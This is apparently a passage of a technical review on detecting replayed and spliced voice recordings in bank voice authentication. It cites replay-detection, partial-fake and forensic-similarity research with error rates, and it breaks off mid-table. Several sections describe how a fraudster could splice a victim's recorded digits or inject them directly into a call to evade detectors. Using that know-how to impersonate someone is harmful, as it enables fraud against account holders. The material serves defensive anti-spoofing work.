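where x is Anna's voice, "mic" is the fraudster's recording microphone, a is the room she spoke in, "spk" is the loudspeaker and b is the room where the fraudster plays the recording. Each of the last four terms is an impulse response, meaning what the device or room does to a single sharp click. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every instant of the voice with a scaled copy of that response and adds up the copies. An echoing room, for example, smears each sound over the sounds that follow. The formula leaves out background noise, which can enter at both recording and playback.

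In the logarithm of the spectrum, convolution becomes addition. As long as the echoes are short,

log|Y(f)| ≈ log|X(f)| + log|Mic(f)| + log|A(f)| + log|Spk(f)| + log|B(f)|

The voice term changes from one speech sound to the next, while the other four stay roughly constant throughout the call. A replay detector looks for this constant part. Speaker verification software often tries to remove it, so that Anna can ring from a new phone without failing the check. Evans and colleagues warn that this compensation may leave some systems open to replay, since it also removes the constant part from the fraudster's recording.

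The changes that playback makes to a recording can be very faint. In *On the study of replay and voice conversion attacks to text-dependent speaker verification*, Wu and Li (2015) played phrases through one laptop and recorded them on another. They found it hard to tell the spectrogram of a live phrase from that of its replay.

### Loudspeaker playback and direct injection

Wu and Li distinguish attacks at the microphone from attacks during transmission, which need no loudspeaker. This distinction is close to ASVspoof's split between physical and logical access.

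| Stage | Live caller | Recording played into a handset | Recording fed directly into the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room where Anna spoke | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microphone that picked up her voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loudspeaker | No | Yes | No |
| Room where the recording is played | No | Yes | No |
| Second microphone | No | Yes | No |

A recording fed directly into the call has been through one room and one microphone, like live speech. It may sound odd if the fraudster recorded Anna from across a café, but a recording of one of her phone calls would have little room echo. *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* (Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues) states that no method could tell an exact digital copy, injected past the microphone, from genuine speech. That is true of methods that examine only the sound of the call, but a bank that had kept the original could recognise the copy.

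The replay experiments below used loudspeakers, or simulated them, so their error rates do not apply to injected recordings.

### Classifying the traces

Early work relied on the victim having been recorded from a distance. In *Preventing replay attacks on speaker verification systems*, Villalba and Lleida (2011) assumed that the fraudster used a distant microphone and then played the recording into a telephone handset. Alegre and colleagues report that in an earlier test by Villalba and Lleida with five speakers, such attacks raised false acceptance from 1% to almost 70%.

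Their detector measures several acoustic features of the call. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) explains that a recording made at a distance contains more noise and echo, which flatten the spectrum and reduce the signal's modulation, the rise and fall in its strength. The detector then classifies the call with a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between genuine and replayed examples, placed as far as possible from both.

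Villalba and Lleida tested a replay detector with 20 speakers over landline and mobile connections, and its error rates were below 10% in every condition. They also built a separate detector for cut-and-paste speech. The telephone lines make the test unusually relevant to a bank, but the recordings were made with a distant microphone, which gives the detector a strong cue that a recording made close to the mouth would lack. *An assessment of automatic speaker verification vulnerabilities to replay spoofing attacks* (2016) later reported that a method analysing spectrogram patterns outperformed far-field detection, which looks for signs of a distant microphone.

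The 2017 ASVspoof challenge used a much wider range of equipment. Its genuine speech came mostly from RedDots, a collection of short phrases that volunteers around the world had recorded on Android phones. The organisers and other contributors played these recordings through various loudspeakers and recorded them again, extending an existing collection called RedDots Replayed. In this scenario, the attacker already has a digital copy of the target's phrase, so a detector cannot look for traces of a distant first microphone.

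The evaluation set had 1,298 genuine and 12,008 replayed recordings from 24 speakers. Kinnunen and colleagues count 110 combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder, but *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) gives 62. The training set had only three combinations, so teams could not just train their detectors to recognize the devices used in the evaluation.

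The organisers' baseline used two statistical models of cepstral features, one for genuine speech and one for replayed speech. It scored each recording by how much better it fitted the genuine model than the replay model, much as Masuko and colleagues' system compared a customer with speakers in general. Its EER was 24.77%. Of 49 teams, 20 did better, and the best reached 6.73%. Replays made with good equipment were the hardest to detect, while those made with a netbook loudspeaker and a webcam microphone were usually easy. The organisers concluded that replay seemed harder to detect than synthetic speech.

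*A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* helps explain the difficulty. It divides the spectrum into 23 bands and calculates for each band

F_i = (μ_g − μ_r)² / (σ_g² + σ_r²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the band's values in genuine (g) and replayed (r) speech. A high F means that the band separates the two well. The pattern of F across the bands hardly changed with the speaker or the phrase, but it changed a great deal with the playback and recording devices. The high bands were the most useful, and the differences between devices lay mostly in the low and middle ones. With the same classifier, the EER on the challenge's development set was 24.87% for features that emphasise low frequencies and 8.85% for features that emphasise high ones.

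Witkowski (2025), in *Robust speaker verification with reverberation suppression and spoofing detection*, also found useful replay cues at high frequencies, for example between 6 and 8 kHz. Replay is therefore harder to detect on narrowband telephone calls, which are limited to 4 kHz. These calls lose many of the best cues and keep the frequencies where the cues depend most on the fraudster's equipment.

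Simulating the replays in the 2019 challenge let the organisers control the conditions (*ASVspoof 2019*, 2019). The simulations covered 27 acoustic environments and nine types of attack (*Speech Replay Detection with x-Vector Attack Embeddings and Spectral Features*, 2019). The 2019 and 2021 replay tasks both used genuine speech, so they are closer to the case of a spliced code than the synthetic-speech tasks are.

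### Replay detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test whether playback can hide a voice clone. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on genuine and synthetic speech replayed through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the replays. Retraining it with echoes measured in the same set-ups lowered the rate to about 11%. Adding plain noise to the original files had little effect, so the loudspeakers and rooms probably caused the increase.

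The same detector classified 97.7% of the replayed genuine recordings as genuine. Müller and colleagues count these as correct answers because they were testing for synthetic speech, but a bank would count them as false acceptances. The result supports the concern that a clone detector may accept a splice of a person's real digits.

*EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) labels replayed genuine speech as fake, which is the right test here because those recordings are the most like a played-back splice. Its wav2vec 2.0 detector, trained on replays from a laptop and a tablet, had an EER of 0.27% on new recordings from the same devices and 11.86% when the loudspeakers, recorders, room, speakers and voice generators were all unfamiliar. At the threshold for the second figure, it caught 99.7% of clones fed in directly and 97.1% of replayed clones, but only 67.6% of replayed genuine speech.

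*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did much better on the same test. Its detector checks separately whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether the speech has been replayed. To detect replay, it combines features from a self-supervised front end with cepstral features like those in the 2017 baseline. The EER fell to 3.05%, but rose to 8.11% without the cepstral features.

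He and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for replayed genuine speech at that threshold, but the size of the test set limits how low it could be. The set has 19,200 fakes, of which 6,400 are replayed genuine recordings. An EER of 3.05% means the detector missed about 586 fakes. Even if all of them were replayed genuine speech, the detector would still have caught at least 90% of that group.

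Performance still depends heavily on the equipment. He and colleagues also built a collection of about 185,000 replayed clones in Chinese, using nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. Their detector correctly classified 97% of recordings from unfamiliar voice generators, but 83% from unfamiliar devices and 74% when both were unfamiliar. A fraudster's loudspeaker will usually be unfamiliar to the bank, so the lower figures are a better guide to how it would perform in practice. EchoFake also uses audio sampled at 16 kHz, twice the narrowband rate, so its error rates may not hold on a phone line.

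### Comparing a call with stored attempts

A bank can also check for a recording by comparing each new attempt with earlier ones. People never say a phrase exactly the same way twice, so an attempt that matches an earlier one too closely is probably a copy.

*Playback attack detection for text-dependent speaker verification over telephone channels* describes a system of this kind, based on a method for recognising music. The system computes a spectrogram of the call, marks its strongest peaks, and pairs those that are close together. The spacing of each pair in time and frequency acts as a fingerprint. The system compares these pairs with those from the customer's stored attempts, adjusts the similarity score, and treats the call as a replay if the score is too high. The peaks tend to survive noise and a change of phone line, so the method suits telephone recordings.

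The adjustment matters because some people repeat a phrase more consistently than others. In earlier work by Shang and Stevenson, scoring similarity in relative terms reduced the EER from 11.94% to 6.81%. The peak-matching system had an average EER of 1.0% when tested on telephone recordings of 175 people and three types of attack.

That is far better than the channel classifiers of the time, but the task was easier because every replay in the test was a modified copy of an attempt the system had already stored. If the fraudster recorded Anna during a fake survey call, the bank has no original to compare the replay with. Kinnunen and colleagues add that the method needs a database that keeps growing, and for a bank this means storing customers' voices indefinitely.

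### Both methods against a spliced code

Suppose the fraudster answers the prompt "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three" with digits from several of Anna's earlier calls. No stored call contains that sequence. Peak pairs within each digit still match, but the matches are spread over several recordings, and there may be too few in any one recording to raise an alarm. The reported 1.0% EER is for complete, fixed pass-phrases, so it doesn't measure how well the method detects spliced digits.

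The bank could instead cut its stored calls into digits and compare each digit of a new code with every stored recording of the same digit. This would find copied digits in any order, but it requires many more comparisons. With 50 stored six-digit codes, the bank has about 30 examples of each digit, so a new code needs about 180 comparisons. If each comparison had a 0.1% chance of a false match, independently of the others, about 16% of genuine calls would contain at least one false match (1 − 0.999^180). Requiring matches at two different positions in the code would reduce this to about 1.2%, and the check should still catch a splice made wholly from stored digits. The true false-match rate for single digits could be much higher than 0.1%, because a digit lasts only a fraction of a second and contains few peaks.

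A bank can also compare repeated digits within a single call, which requires no stored calls. About 85% of random six-digit codes contain some digit more than once. In the example above, a fraudster with only one recording of "seven" has to use it twice, and the two copies will match far more closely than two live sevens would. The bank could also keep rejected attempts and compare later calls with them, in case a fraudster tries again with the same recorded digits. These are inferences from how matching works, and a bank would have to test them on real calls.

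Channel classification doesn't depend on the order of the digits. If the fraudster plays the splice through a loudspeaker, the loudspeaker and room affect every digit in the same way, as they would in an unedited recording. A replay detector should therefore do about as well on a played-back splice as on other replayed genuine speech, of which the EchoFake detector missed a third.

Direct injection, where the fraudster feeds the splice straight into the call, removes that advantage. Digit matching can still work if the bank has the source recordings. If it doesn't, neither method can detect much beyond flaws in the original recordings.

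### Signs of a live caller

Liveness detection looks for evidence that a person is speaking into the phone at that moment. One possible cue is the breath pop, the sound made when air from a "p" or "b" hits a nearby microphone. A loudspeaker reproduces the sound of speech without the same puff of air. The bank could in principle detect pops from the audio alone, but reading a code produces few of them because no English digit contains a "p" or "b". Ordinary telephone lines also largely remove the very low frequencies that carry much of a pop's energy. A splice may also include pops from the original recordings.

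Other cues must be measured on the caller's device. *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes VoiceLive, which uses a smartphone's two microphones. Different speech sounds come from slightly different places in the mouth and nose, so the delay between their arrival at the top and bottom microphones changes as a person talks. At 192,000 samples per second, sound travels 1.77 millimetres between samples, which is fine enough to measure the change. A loudspeaker does not reproduce the same pattern.

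Moving the phone also changes the delays. VoiceLive uses the gyroscope, loudspeaker and microphones to work out the phone's distance and angle from the person speaking, and corrects for them. With 12 participants, it had an EER of about 1% for known phrases and 2% for free speech. The result is promising, but 12 people is a small sample for a system that depends on mouth shape and how someone holds a phone.

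Microphone arrays also use direction. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) maps the energy arriving from different directions, because a mouth and a loudspeaker radiate sound differently. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) argues that such spatial cues are hard for attackers to copy, though unfamiliar environments remain one of the main difficulties for detection. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) applies arrays to liveness detection on smart speakers.

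An ordinary phone call gives the bank only one channel of audio, so it can't check gyroscope readings or the delay between microphones. To use those cues, the bank would need Anna to call through its own app, which would have to obtain the raw sound from both microphones. Even then, a fraudster who could replace the phone's microphone signal might be able to falsify the sensor readings.

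## Detecting joins between recorded digits

If a fraudster feeds spliced recordings of Anna's digits directly into the call, a detector can catch the splice only from the joins and the differences between the pieces.

Current detectors react to some joins in genuine speech, but researchers usually treat this as an error and try to train them to ignore the joins. No published test appears to use random codes assembled from one person's recorded digits, which is the most relevant case. A bank should therefore not assume that a detector will catch a spliced code, even if it detects cloned voices well.

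### Traces of a join

Suppose the prompt is again "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three" and the fraudster answers with six recorded digits. The spliced recording has five joins, and each can leave several traces.

| Trace | What can go wrong at a join | Effect of a pause between the digits |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | The sound wave jumps from one height to another and makes a click | The wave is close to zero on both sides, so the jump is small |
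| Pitch | The voice changes pitch too abruptly, or a digit has the melody of another position in the code | The abrupt change disappears, but the wrong melody remains |
| Background noise | Hiss, hum or street noise changes | The change is easier to measure because no speech covers it |
| Room echo | The echo of one digit stops short, or the next digit has a different echo | A long pause lets the echo die away naturally; a short one may expose the cut |
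| Rhythm | The digits do not fit a single speaking rate | The lengths of the pauses can also be wrong |
| Blending of neighbouring sounds | The end of a digit anticipates a sound that does not follow | Little blending is expected, so little is missing |

Many people pause between digits when they read a code aloud. Joining recordings at these pauses makes it easier for a fraudster to avoid clicks and blend the digits together, but there is no speech to mask changes in the background noise. If a fan's hum stops between "zero" and "seven", the change is easier to notice in a pause than during a vowel.

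If the digits come from six different calls, the noise, echo and microphone can change at every join. If they all come from Anna's enrolment, when she said every digit from zero to nine in one session, these stay much the same, and only pitch, rhythm and blending are likely to reveal the splice.

Older forensic methods relied heavily on mismatches in recording conditions. According to *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cutting and joining authentic speech leaves breaks at the joins and mismatches in the background or the "electrical-network signature", a faint hum from the mains supply. The hum's frequency drifts slightly over time, so it may not match between pieces recorded at different times.

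A six-digit splice has five joins, and a detector can catch it by detecting any one of them. If the detector caught each join half the time, independently of the others, it would detect at least one in 97% of spliced codes (1 − 0.5^5). A genuine code also has five transitions between digits, and if the detector misclassified 1% of those as joins, it would flag 4.9% of genuine codes (1 − 0.99^5). In practice the joins are not independent, because one fraudster made all five with the same material and software. A detector that misses the first will often miss the rest.

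### Comparing the call with an enrolled phrase

In 2011, Villalba and Lleida built a detector for cut-and-paste attacks, in which somebody forges the requested sentence by joining short recordings. The detector compares the call with the customer's enrolment speech.

The detector compares contours, meaning the path that a measurement follows through a phrase. One contour tracks pitch, and the others track the shape of the spectrum through cepstral coefficients. Anna never says a phrase at exactly the same speed twice, so the detector first has to line up the two recordings. It uses dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest alignment with the rule

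D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

Here d(i, j) is the difference between frame i of the enrolled phrase and frame j of the call, and D(i, j) is the lowest total difference over all ways of aligning the two recordings up to those frames. The three options inside the brackets let the method advance in one recording, in the other, or in both. A slow "seven" therefore adds little to the total, but a pitch contour that jumps where Anna's normally glides adds more, because stretching cannot make the two match.

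The researchers tested this detector, like their replay detector, on 20 speakers over landline and mobile connections, and error rates stayed under 10%. This is the closest published test to a spliced code, but an error rate near 10% would be far too high for a bank, which would turn away about 100 of every 1,000 genuine callers if the rate applied to them.

The method also needs an enrolled recording of the same phrase. The contour of "four, zero, seven" is a poor guide to how Anna would say "seven, four, zero", because each digit has new neighbours and a new position. The bank has the right recording on file if the pass-phrase is fixed, but almost certainly not if the code is six random digits, since there are a million possibilities. Using random codes to block simple replay therefore also removes the reference this detector needs.

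A bank could try comparing pairs of digits instead. There are 100 ordered pairs, from "zero, zero" to "nine, nine", and each six-digit code contains five, so covering them all would take at least 20 carefully chosen codes. If the codes were random, 20 would cover about 63 pairs on average and 50 would cover about 92. A fraudster who needs only single digits would have nearly all ten after five codes, so the bank would collect reference pairs much more slowly than the fraudster collects digits. Comparing pairs would also miss the intonation of the whole code, and nobody appears to have tested the idea.

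### Unit selection, the nearest attack in ASVspoof

Unit selection, which MaryTTS uses to build sentences from recorded pieces of a person's voice, is the ASVspoof attack most like a digit splice. It was the hardest attack to detect in 2015, and *ASVspoof 2019* again included attacks that join waveforms.

ASVspoof 5 included two such systems. Wang and colleagues list A12, an in-house system, among the development attacks and A19, which is MaryTTS, among the evaluation attacks. Teams in the closed condition could test their detectors on A12 but could not train on it.

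Wang and colleagues report that A19 was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition, where teams could use only the official training data. It was also the hardest for closed entries that combined fake detection with speaker verification. In the open condition, where most teams used self-supervised front ends, A19 was among the easiest to detect.

One plausible explanation is that the closed-condition detectors had learned the traces of eight particular speech generators, which joined recordings do not contain. A self-supervised front end has processed far more genuine speech, so it may represent an odd transition between real sounds as unusual. That would be encouraging for a bank, because a detector might then learn something about joins without training on digit splices.

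However, this comparison is limited because a digit splice of the example code has only five joins, all between words. The code has about 23 separate speech sounds, so MaryTTS would make about 23 joins if it took every diphone from a different place.

A digit splice could still be easier to detect than MaryTTS speech, because a fraudster with only one usable "seven" has to use it even if its pitch and background don't match the other digits, while MaryTTS can select pieces that fit together well. The A19 results don't show which is harder to catch.

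### Partial fakes

Most of the recent research on joined speech concerns partial fakes, in which some words in a genuine recording are synthetic. Zhang and colleagues give the example of replacing one word to change "I won the election" to "I stole the election".

Much of this work uses four collections. Details of the first three come from a survey by He, Yi and colleagues (2025), *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio*.

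| Collection | Language | Partial fakes | Genuine recordings | Number of partial fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | English | Random stretches of genuine speech replaced with synthetic speech, and the reverse | 12,483 | 108,978 |
| Half-Truth | Mandarin | Synthetic words inserted with regard to meaning and word boundaries | 53,612 | 53,612 |
| ADD 2023, Track 2 | Mandarin | Synthetic or genuine clips inserted, with noise and format changes in the test set | 55,467 | 63,831 |
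| LlamaPartialSpoof | English | A language model rewrites part of a sentence and a voice clone says the new words | 10,573 | 96,582 |

ADD is a series of Chinese-organised challenges on faked audio. Its 2023 collection is the only one of the four with inserts of genuine audio, which the survey calls "truth for truth" edits.

The most common way to find a partial fake is frame-level classification. The detector divides the recording into short frames, often 20 milliseconds long, and gives each a probability of being synthetic. A three-second code has 150 frames of that length. A frame-level EER is calculated over frames instead of whole recordings, so it measures how well the detector locates the fake words.

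Boundary detection looks for the places where speech changes from genuine to synthetic or back. Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2026), in *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech*, define a boundary between two frames as

b_t = 1 if y_(t+1) ≠ y_t, and 0 otherwise

where y_t is the label of frame t, genuine or synthetic. This definition is a problem for spliced codes. All of Anna's recorded digits have the label "genuine", so b_t is 0 at all five joins. A detector trained on such a splice would learn that nothing happens there.

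Rimon and colleagues' method has two stages. A boundary detector cuts the recording wherever it finds a change, and a second network decides whether each piece is genuine or synthetic. When they combined several versions of each network, the boundary detector had an EER of 2.49% on PartialSpoof and 0.08% on Half-Truth. The full system's EER, measured over 20-millisecond frames, was 6.55% on PartialSpoof and 0.01% on Half-Truth. For whole recordings in PartialSpoof, it was 0.58%.

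These are strong results for partial fakes, but the second stage would probably miss a digit splice even if the first stage found all five joins. The second stage would receive six pieces of Anna's real voice and should classify each one as genuine. The bank would have to treat the first stage's output as separate evidence.

In *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization*, Ye, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the same definition of a boundary and train one network to classify frames, boundaries and whole stretches of speech together. They explicitly aim to separate changes in authenticity from ordinary acoustic variation, such as a change in sound or recording conditions. This makes sense for partial fakes, but a change in recording conditions may be the best evidence of a digit splice.

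Ye and colleagues' method had an EER of 2.52% on PartialSpoof with 160-millisecond frames, and 0.07% on Half-Truth. Frames of 160 milliseconds are easier to classify than 20-millisecond ones, but the method still did better than Rimon and colleagues' older one, which had an EER of 5.29% at 160 milliseconds. Adding boundary learning alone lowered Ye and colleagues' EER on PartialSpoof only slightly, from 2.86% to 2.59%.

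### Why results vary between collections

When Ye and colleagues trained their network on PartialSpoof and tested it on LlamaPartialSpoof, the equal error rate rose to 37.10%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both collections are in English and contain synthetic inserts, but LlamaPartialSpoof uses newer voice clones, and the version they tested blends the pieces together at the joins.

Part of the problem seems to be that detectors learn the joining method used in their training data. According to earlier findings described by He and colleagues, detectors trained on partial fakes focus on the transitions left by PartialSpoof's joining method. Zhang and colleagues also report that such detectors rely more on artefacts at the joins than on other cues.

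*Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) describes a detector that learns a separate label for "concatenated parts", the stretches without speech where two segments meet. Without that label, its EER for whole recordings on PartialSpoof rose from 1.31% to 21.31%. Most of the detector's accuracy therefore depended on learning what the gaps at the joins sound like.

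This is the best evidence that a detector may be able to find a splice made in the pause between digits. However, the label helped much less on LlamaPartialSpoof, where it lowered the EER from 25.10% to 19.71%. The detector had learned to detect the joins in one collection but detected only some of those in the other. The LlamaPartialSpoof result is the better guide for a bank, which does not know how a fraudster will join the digits. Both collections also join genuine speech to synthetic speech, and the change of voice source may be audible in the gap.

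A detector that does not look for joins can do better on LlamaPartialSpoof. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an EER of 5.61% for ARCAS on whole recordings, against 24.49% for the best detector trained on PartialSpoof. ARCAS also had the lowest error rate on ASVspoof 5. It gives one verdict for the whole recording, and its success depends on how much of the recording is synthetic.

| Synthetic share of the recording | Fakes caught |
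|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95.08% |
| 25–50% | 65.17% |
| 10–25% | 26.73% |
| Under 10% | 4.00% |

ARCAS missed 24,109 fakes in this test, about 19% of the total, and all but 11 of them were partial fakes. With that many misses, the table must use a higher threshold than the one used for the equal error rate (EER). Lowering the threshold would catch more fakes, but many of the missed ones scored far below it. The median score of the missed fakes was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means fake.

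If a fraudster had recordings of five of the six digits and cloned the missing one, about 17% of the code would be synthetic, assuming the digits were equally long. That falls in the band of the table where ARCAS caught 27%. With two cloned digits, the share would be 33%, in the band where it caught 65%. These rates are only a rough guide, because the test used sentences, not codes. The table doesn't cover splices made entirely of recorded digits, because they contain no synthetic speech.

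### Joined speech and synthetic speech

A bank needs to know whether a recording contains a join and whether any part of it is synthetic. The answers can differ, and much of the confusion about splices comes from treating the two questions as one.

| What reaches the bank | Join? | Synthetic speech? | Should the bank accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna reading the code live | No | No | Yes |
| A clone reading the whole code | No | Yes | No |
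| Recorded digits with one cloned digit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recorded digits only | Yes | No | No |

A detector that answers only the second question gives the first and last rows the same verdict.

Accepting the last row would be correct for many other users. A podcast producer who cuts out a cough has joined two pieces of genuine speech, and a detector that called the episode fake would be useless. Zhang and colleagues argue that no edit is fake or harmful in itself, because that depends on whether the people relying on the recording know about the edit and what they trust the recording to show.

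A bank relies on a spoken code being live and unedited. A genuine caller has no reason to edit her own voice in the three seconds after hearing a prompt, so the bank can refuse the call if it finds any deliberate join. This makes the bank's problem simpler than a podcast producer's, but it also means the bank and most researchers want opposite results from the same test.

### Splices made only of genuine speech

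Three of the studies discussed here include results for speech spliced together from one person's genuine recordings. One is Villalba and Lleida's, assuming their cut-and-paste sentences used only the victim's recordings, as the attack requires. The other two date from October 2026.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, ran the more informative of the two. They took 500 genuine recordings of 48 speakers from PartialSpoof and inserted 400 milliseconds of other speech from the same speaker, genuine in one version and synthetic in the other. Each insert was about as long as a spoken digit, so the genuine version is similar to a code with one digit replaced.

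Their detector uses WavLM as a fixed front end and a small network that scores every 20-millisecond frame. They first tested it with its original training on partial fakes, then added spliced examples to the training data, labelling each insert by whether its audio was genuine or synthetic.

| | Original training | Training with spliced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited genuine speech flagged as fake | 2.89% | 2.38% |
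| Genuine splices flagged as fake | 25.63% | 5.48% |
| Synthetic inserts missed | 8.98% | 22.31% |

These rates appear to count frames, so they do not show what share of spliced recordings would set off an alarm, but they can still be compared between rows. With its original training, the detector flagged genuine splices about nine times as often as unedited speech, even though it had not been trained to find them.

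Su and colleagues treat the detector's reaction to splices as an error, because they want it to accept harmless edits. The extra training removed most of that reaction. For a bank worried about spliced codes, this change would seriously weaken its protection, because the retrained detector flags spliced genuine speech only about twice as often as ordinary speech.

Su and colleagues also set thresholds to flag 5% or 1% of genuine speech in PartialSpoof's development data. The original detector flagged genuine splices more often than unedited speech, by 21.6 percentage points at the 5% setting and 8.5 points at the 1% setting. A bank with many honest callers would want a threshold that rejects few of them, but much of the detector's accidental sensitivity to splices disappears at such a threshold.

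The extra training shrank the gap at the 1% setting to about one point, while the rate of missed synthetic inserts rose only from 33.9% to 35.0%. A vendor could therefore make its detector far more tolerant of genuine edits with little measurable loss of accuracy on synthetic speech, and its published error rates might even improve. A bank that looked only at those rates would not see that the detector had become worse at catching splices.

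Su and colleagues also tried averaging the evidence over whole words, but this did badly on short events. With frame-by-frame training, the detector found about 61% of synthetic stretches shorter than a tenth of a second, compared with about 12% with word-level training. A join is even shorter, so a detector that gives each digit a single score may average away the evidence at the digit's edges.

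The other October study, *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (Chen and Koppisetti, 2026), examined joins only as a possible flaw in its main experiment, which tested how detectors respond when a speaker's emotion changes mid-recording. For two of their collections, Chen and Koppisetti made each genuine example by joining two stretches of one person's speech. One collection has 1,600 examples from acted and improvised conversations, and the other has 4,400 from podcasts. The researchers then checked whether the joins had affected the scores.

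Three of the seven detectors tested gave higher fake scores to sections containing the join than to other sections of the same recording. All seven were trained on ASVspoof 2019, without any digit splices. One of the three was Alethia, which Koppisetti helped develop. On the podcast speech, its score rose by 4.5 when the emotion stayed the same and by 4.7 when the emotion changed.

Those scores are log-odds, so a rise of 4.5 multiplies the odds of "fake" by about 90. That would raise a section's probability of being fake from 1% to about 48%. Scores changed little at the same position in synthetic recordings made in one pass, which supports the view that Alethia was reacting to the join rather than to its place in the recording.

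That is a large effect from a single join, and the similar figures for both kinds of example suggest that a change of emotion does not explain it. But the same detectors were almost useless at telling genuine from synthetic speech in these two collections. Alethia's EER was 59.3% on the podcasts and 65.6% on the conversations, so it tended to rate genuine speech as more fake than synthetic speech. The joins may be partly responsible, because only the genuine recordings had them. They cannot be the full explanation, since RawNet2 and AASIST, which have no reported reaction to joins, did even worse on the podcasts.

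The pieces were also much longer than spoken digits. The joined recordings averaged about 9 to 11 seconds and had one join each, often between stretches that differed in content and setting. A spliced code has five joins in about three seconds. The more frequent joins could make the effect stronger, but the pauses and careful reading could make it weaker.

Both studies show that detectors can react to joins in genuine speech without having been trained on them. They also show that only some detectors do so, that the strength varies with the threshold, and that ordinary improvements in training can remove the effect, so a bank should not rely on it.

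### Edits that mix genuine and synthetic inserts

The ADD 2023 challenge is a larger but less direct test, because some of its inserts are genuine clips. The survey by He and colleagues reports results as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged speech that was actually altered with the share of altered speech that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 1.

The winner of the ADD challenge scored 0.61. By 2025 the best published score was 0.74, from a method with an EER of 29.5%. The best methods in the survey reached 0.96 on PartialSpoof, where every insert is synthetic. ADD's genuine inserts may account for some of the difference, but its test set also has added noise, converted audio formats and smoothed joins. The published scores combine genuine and synthetic inserts, so the number of genuine ones the detectors caught cannot be determined from them.

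The challenge winner's results suggest that smoothing and noise matter a great deal. Its boundary detector had an EER of 0.064% on the development recordings, where it could learn how the organisers had joined the pieces. The full system scored only 0.61 on the test recordings. The two measures are different, but the near-perfect boundary detection in development did not carry over.

He and colleagues distinguish three groups of methods, which helps explain these results. Methods that judge each frame as genuine or synthetic may fail when the insert is genuine, and methods that look for joins may fail when somebody has hidden them. The third group compares parts of a recording with one another to find inconsistencies. The method that scored 0.74 is in this group and compares the high-frequency content of different frames, so it might work less well over a telephone.

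The survey also covers copy-move detection, which looks for a segment copied from one place in a recording to another. These methods compare pairs of segments, sometimes with dynamic time warping. A bank could use them to check whether a fraudster has pasted in the same recording of a digit twice.

### Asking whether neighbouring pieces share an origin

Comparing parts of a recording can reveal joins without any examples of splices. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) train a network to decide whether two pieces of audio have the same origin. They then use it to compare neighbouring pieces along a recording, where a sudden drop in similarity suggests a join.

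The network processes both pieces with identical copies of a feature extractor, which reduces each piece to a list of numbers. A second, smaller network shortens the lists to h_A and h_B, multiplies them element by element, and bases its score on all three results:

[h_A, h_B, h_A × h_B]

The product helps the network find features that are strong in both pieces. A score near 1 means the pieces probably share an origin, and a score near 0 means they probably do not.

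Negroni and colleagues look for splices by comparing adjacent half-second windows, moving both forward by a twentieth of a second at a time. A three-second code would give 41 comparisons. They smooth the resulting curve and use its deepest dip as the score for the whole recording.

AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. For deciding whether two separate samples had the same origin, the AUC was 84.1% with half-second pieces and 92.8% with four-second pieces. A spoken digit lasts about half a second, so the method can work with pieces as short as a digit.

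The 84.1% comes from a different task, though. For finding splices, the AUC was 80% on PartialSpoof's development set, which used speech generators from the network's training data, and 69% on the evaluation set, which used new ones. All the inserts were synthetic. Negroni and colleagues also point out that the method caught many of the clearest splices with few false alarms, which is the right balance for a bank, but an AUC of 69% is low.

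In this work, "origin" also refers only to which speech generator produced the audio, and all genuine speech counts as a single origin. Training would therefore increase the similarity between two of Anna's digits even if they came from different calls. Without changes, the method probably would not detect a code spliced from such digits.

A bank could change that by training the network on pairs of digits from its own stored calls, labelled "same origin" if both digits come from the same call and "different origin" if they come from two calls by the same customer. The network would then have to learn differences in noise, echo, microphone and manner of speaking, which are the differences found between digits spliced from separate calls. The bank could compare all 15 pairs of digits in a six-digit code, not only neighbours. Negroni and colleagues did not test this method, and it would fail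 against digits taken from a single recording, because they share an origin.

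## What phone lines and short codes do to detection

Most of the tests described so far used clean recordings, many of them longer than a spoken code. A bank receives about three seconds of speech that has passed through a phone and a network, each of which can remove evidence of a fake or make genuine speech look faked. Training detectors on telephone audio recovers much of the accuracy they lose on voice clones over the phone, but nobody appears to have measured how a phone line affects detection of a code spliced from recorded digits.

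### What a call does to the sound

When Anna reads "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three", her phone changes the sound before sending it. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of an internet call. Software on the caller's side suppresses background noise, cancels echo and compresses the speech with a codec. The network delays some packets of audio and loses others. Software at the other end decodes the speech, adjusts its volume and may add high frequencies that the codec left out. A mobile call goes through similar stages.

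| Stage | Evidence of a fake that it can remove | False signs that it can add to genuine speech |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | Faint traces of synthesis; changes in background noise between spliced digits | Background that cuts in and out around each word |
| Volume control | Differences in loudness between spliced digits | Flattened loudness and raised background noise |
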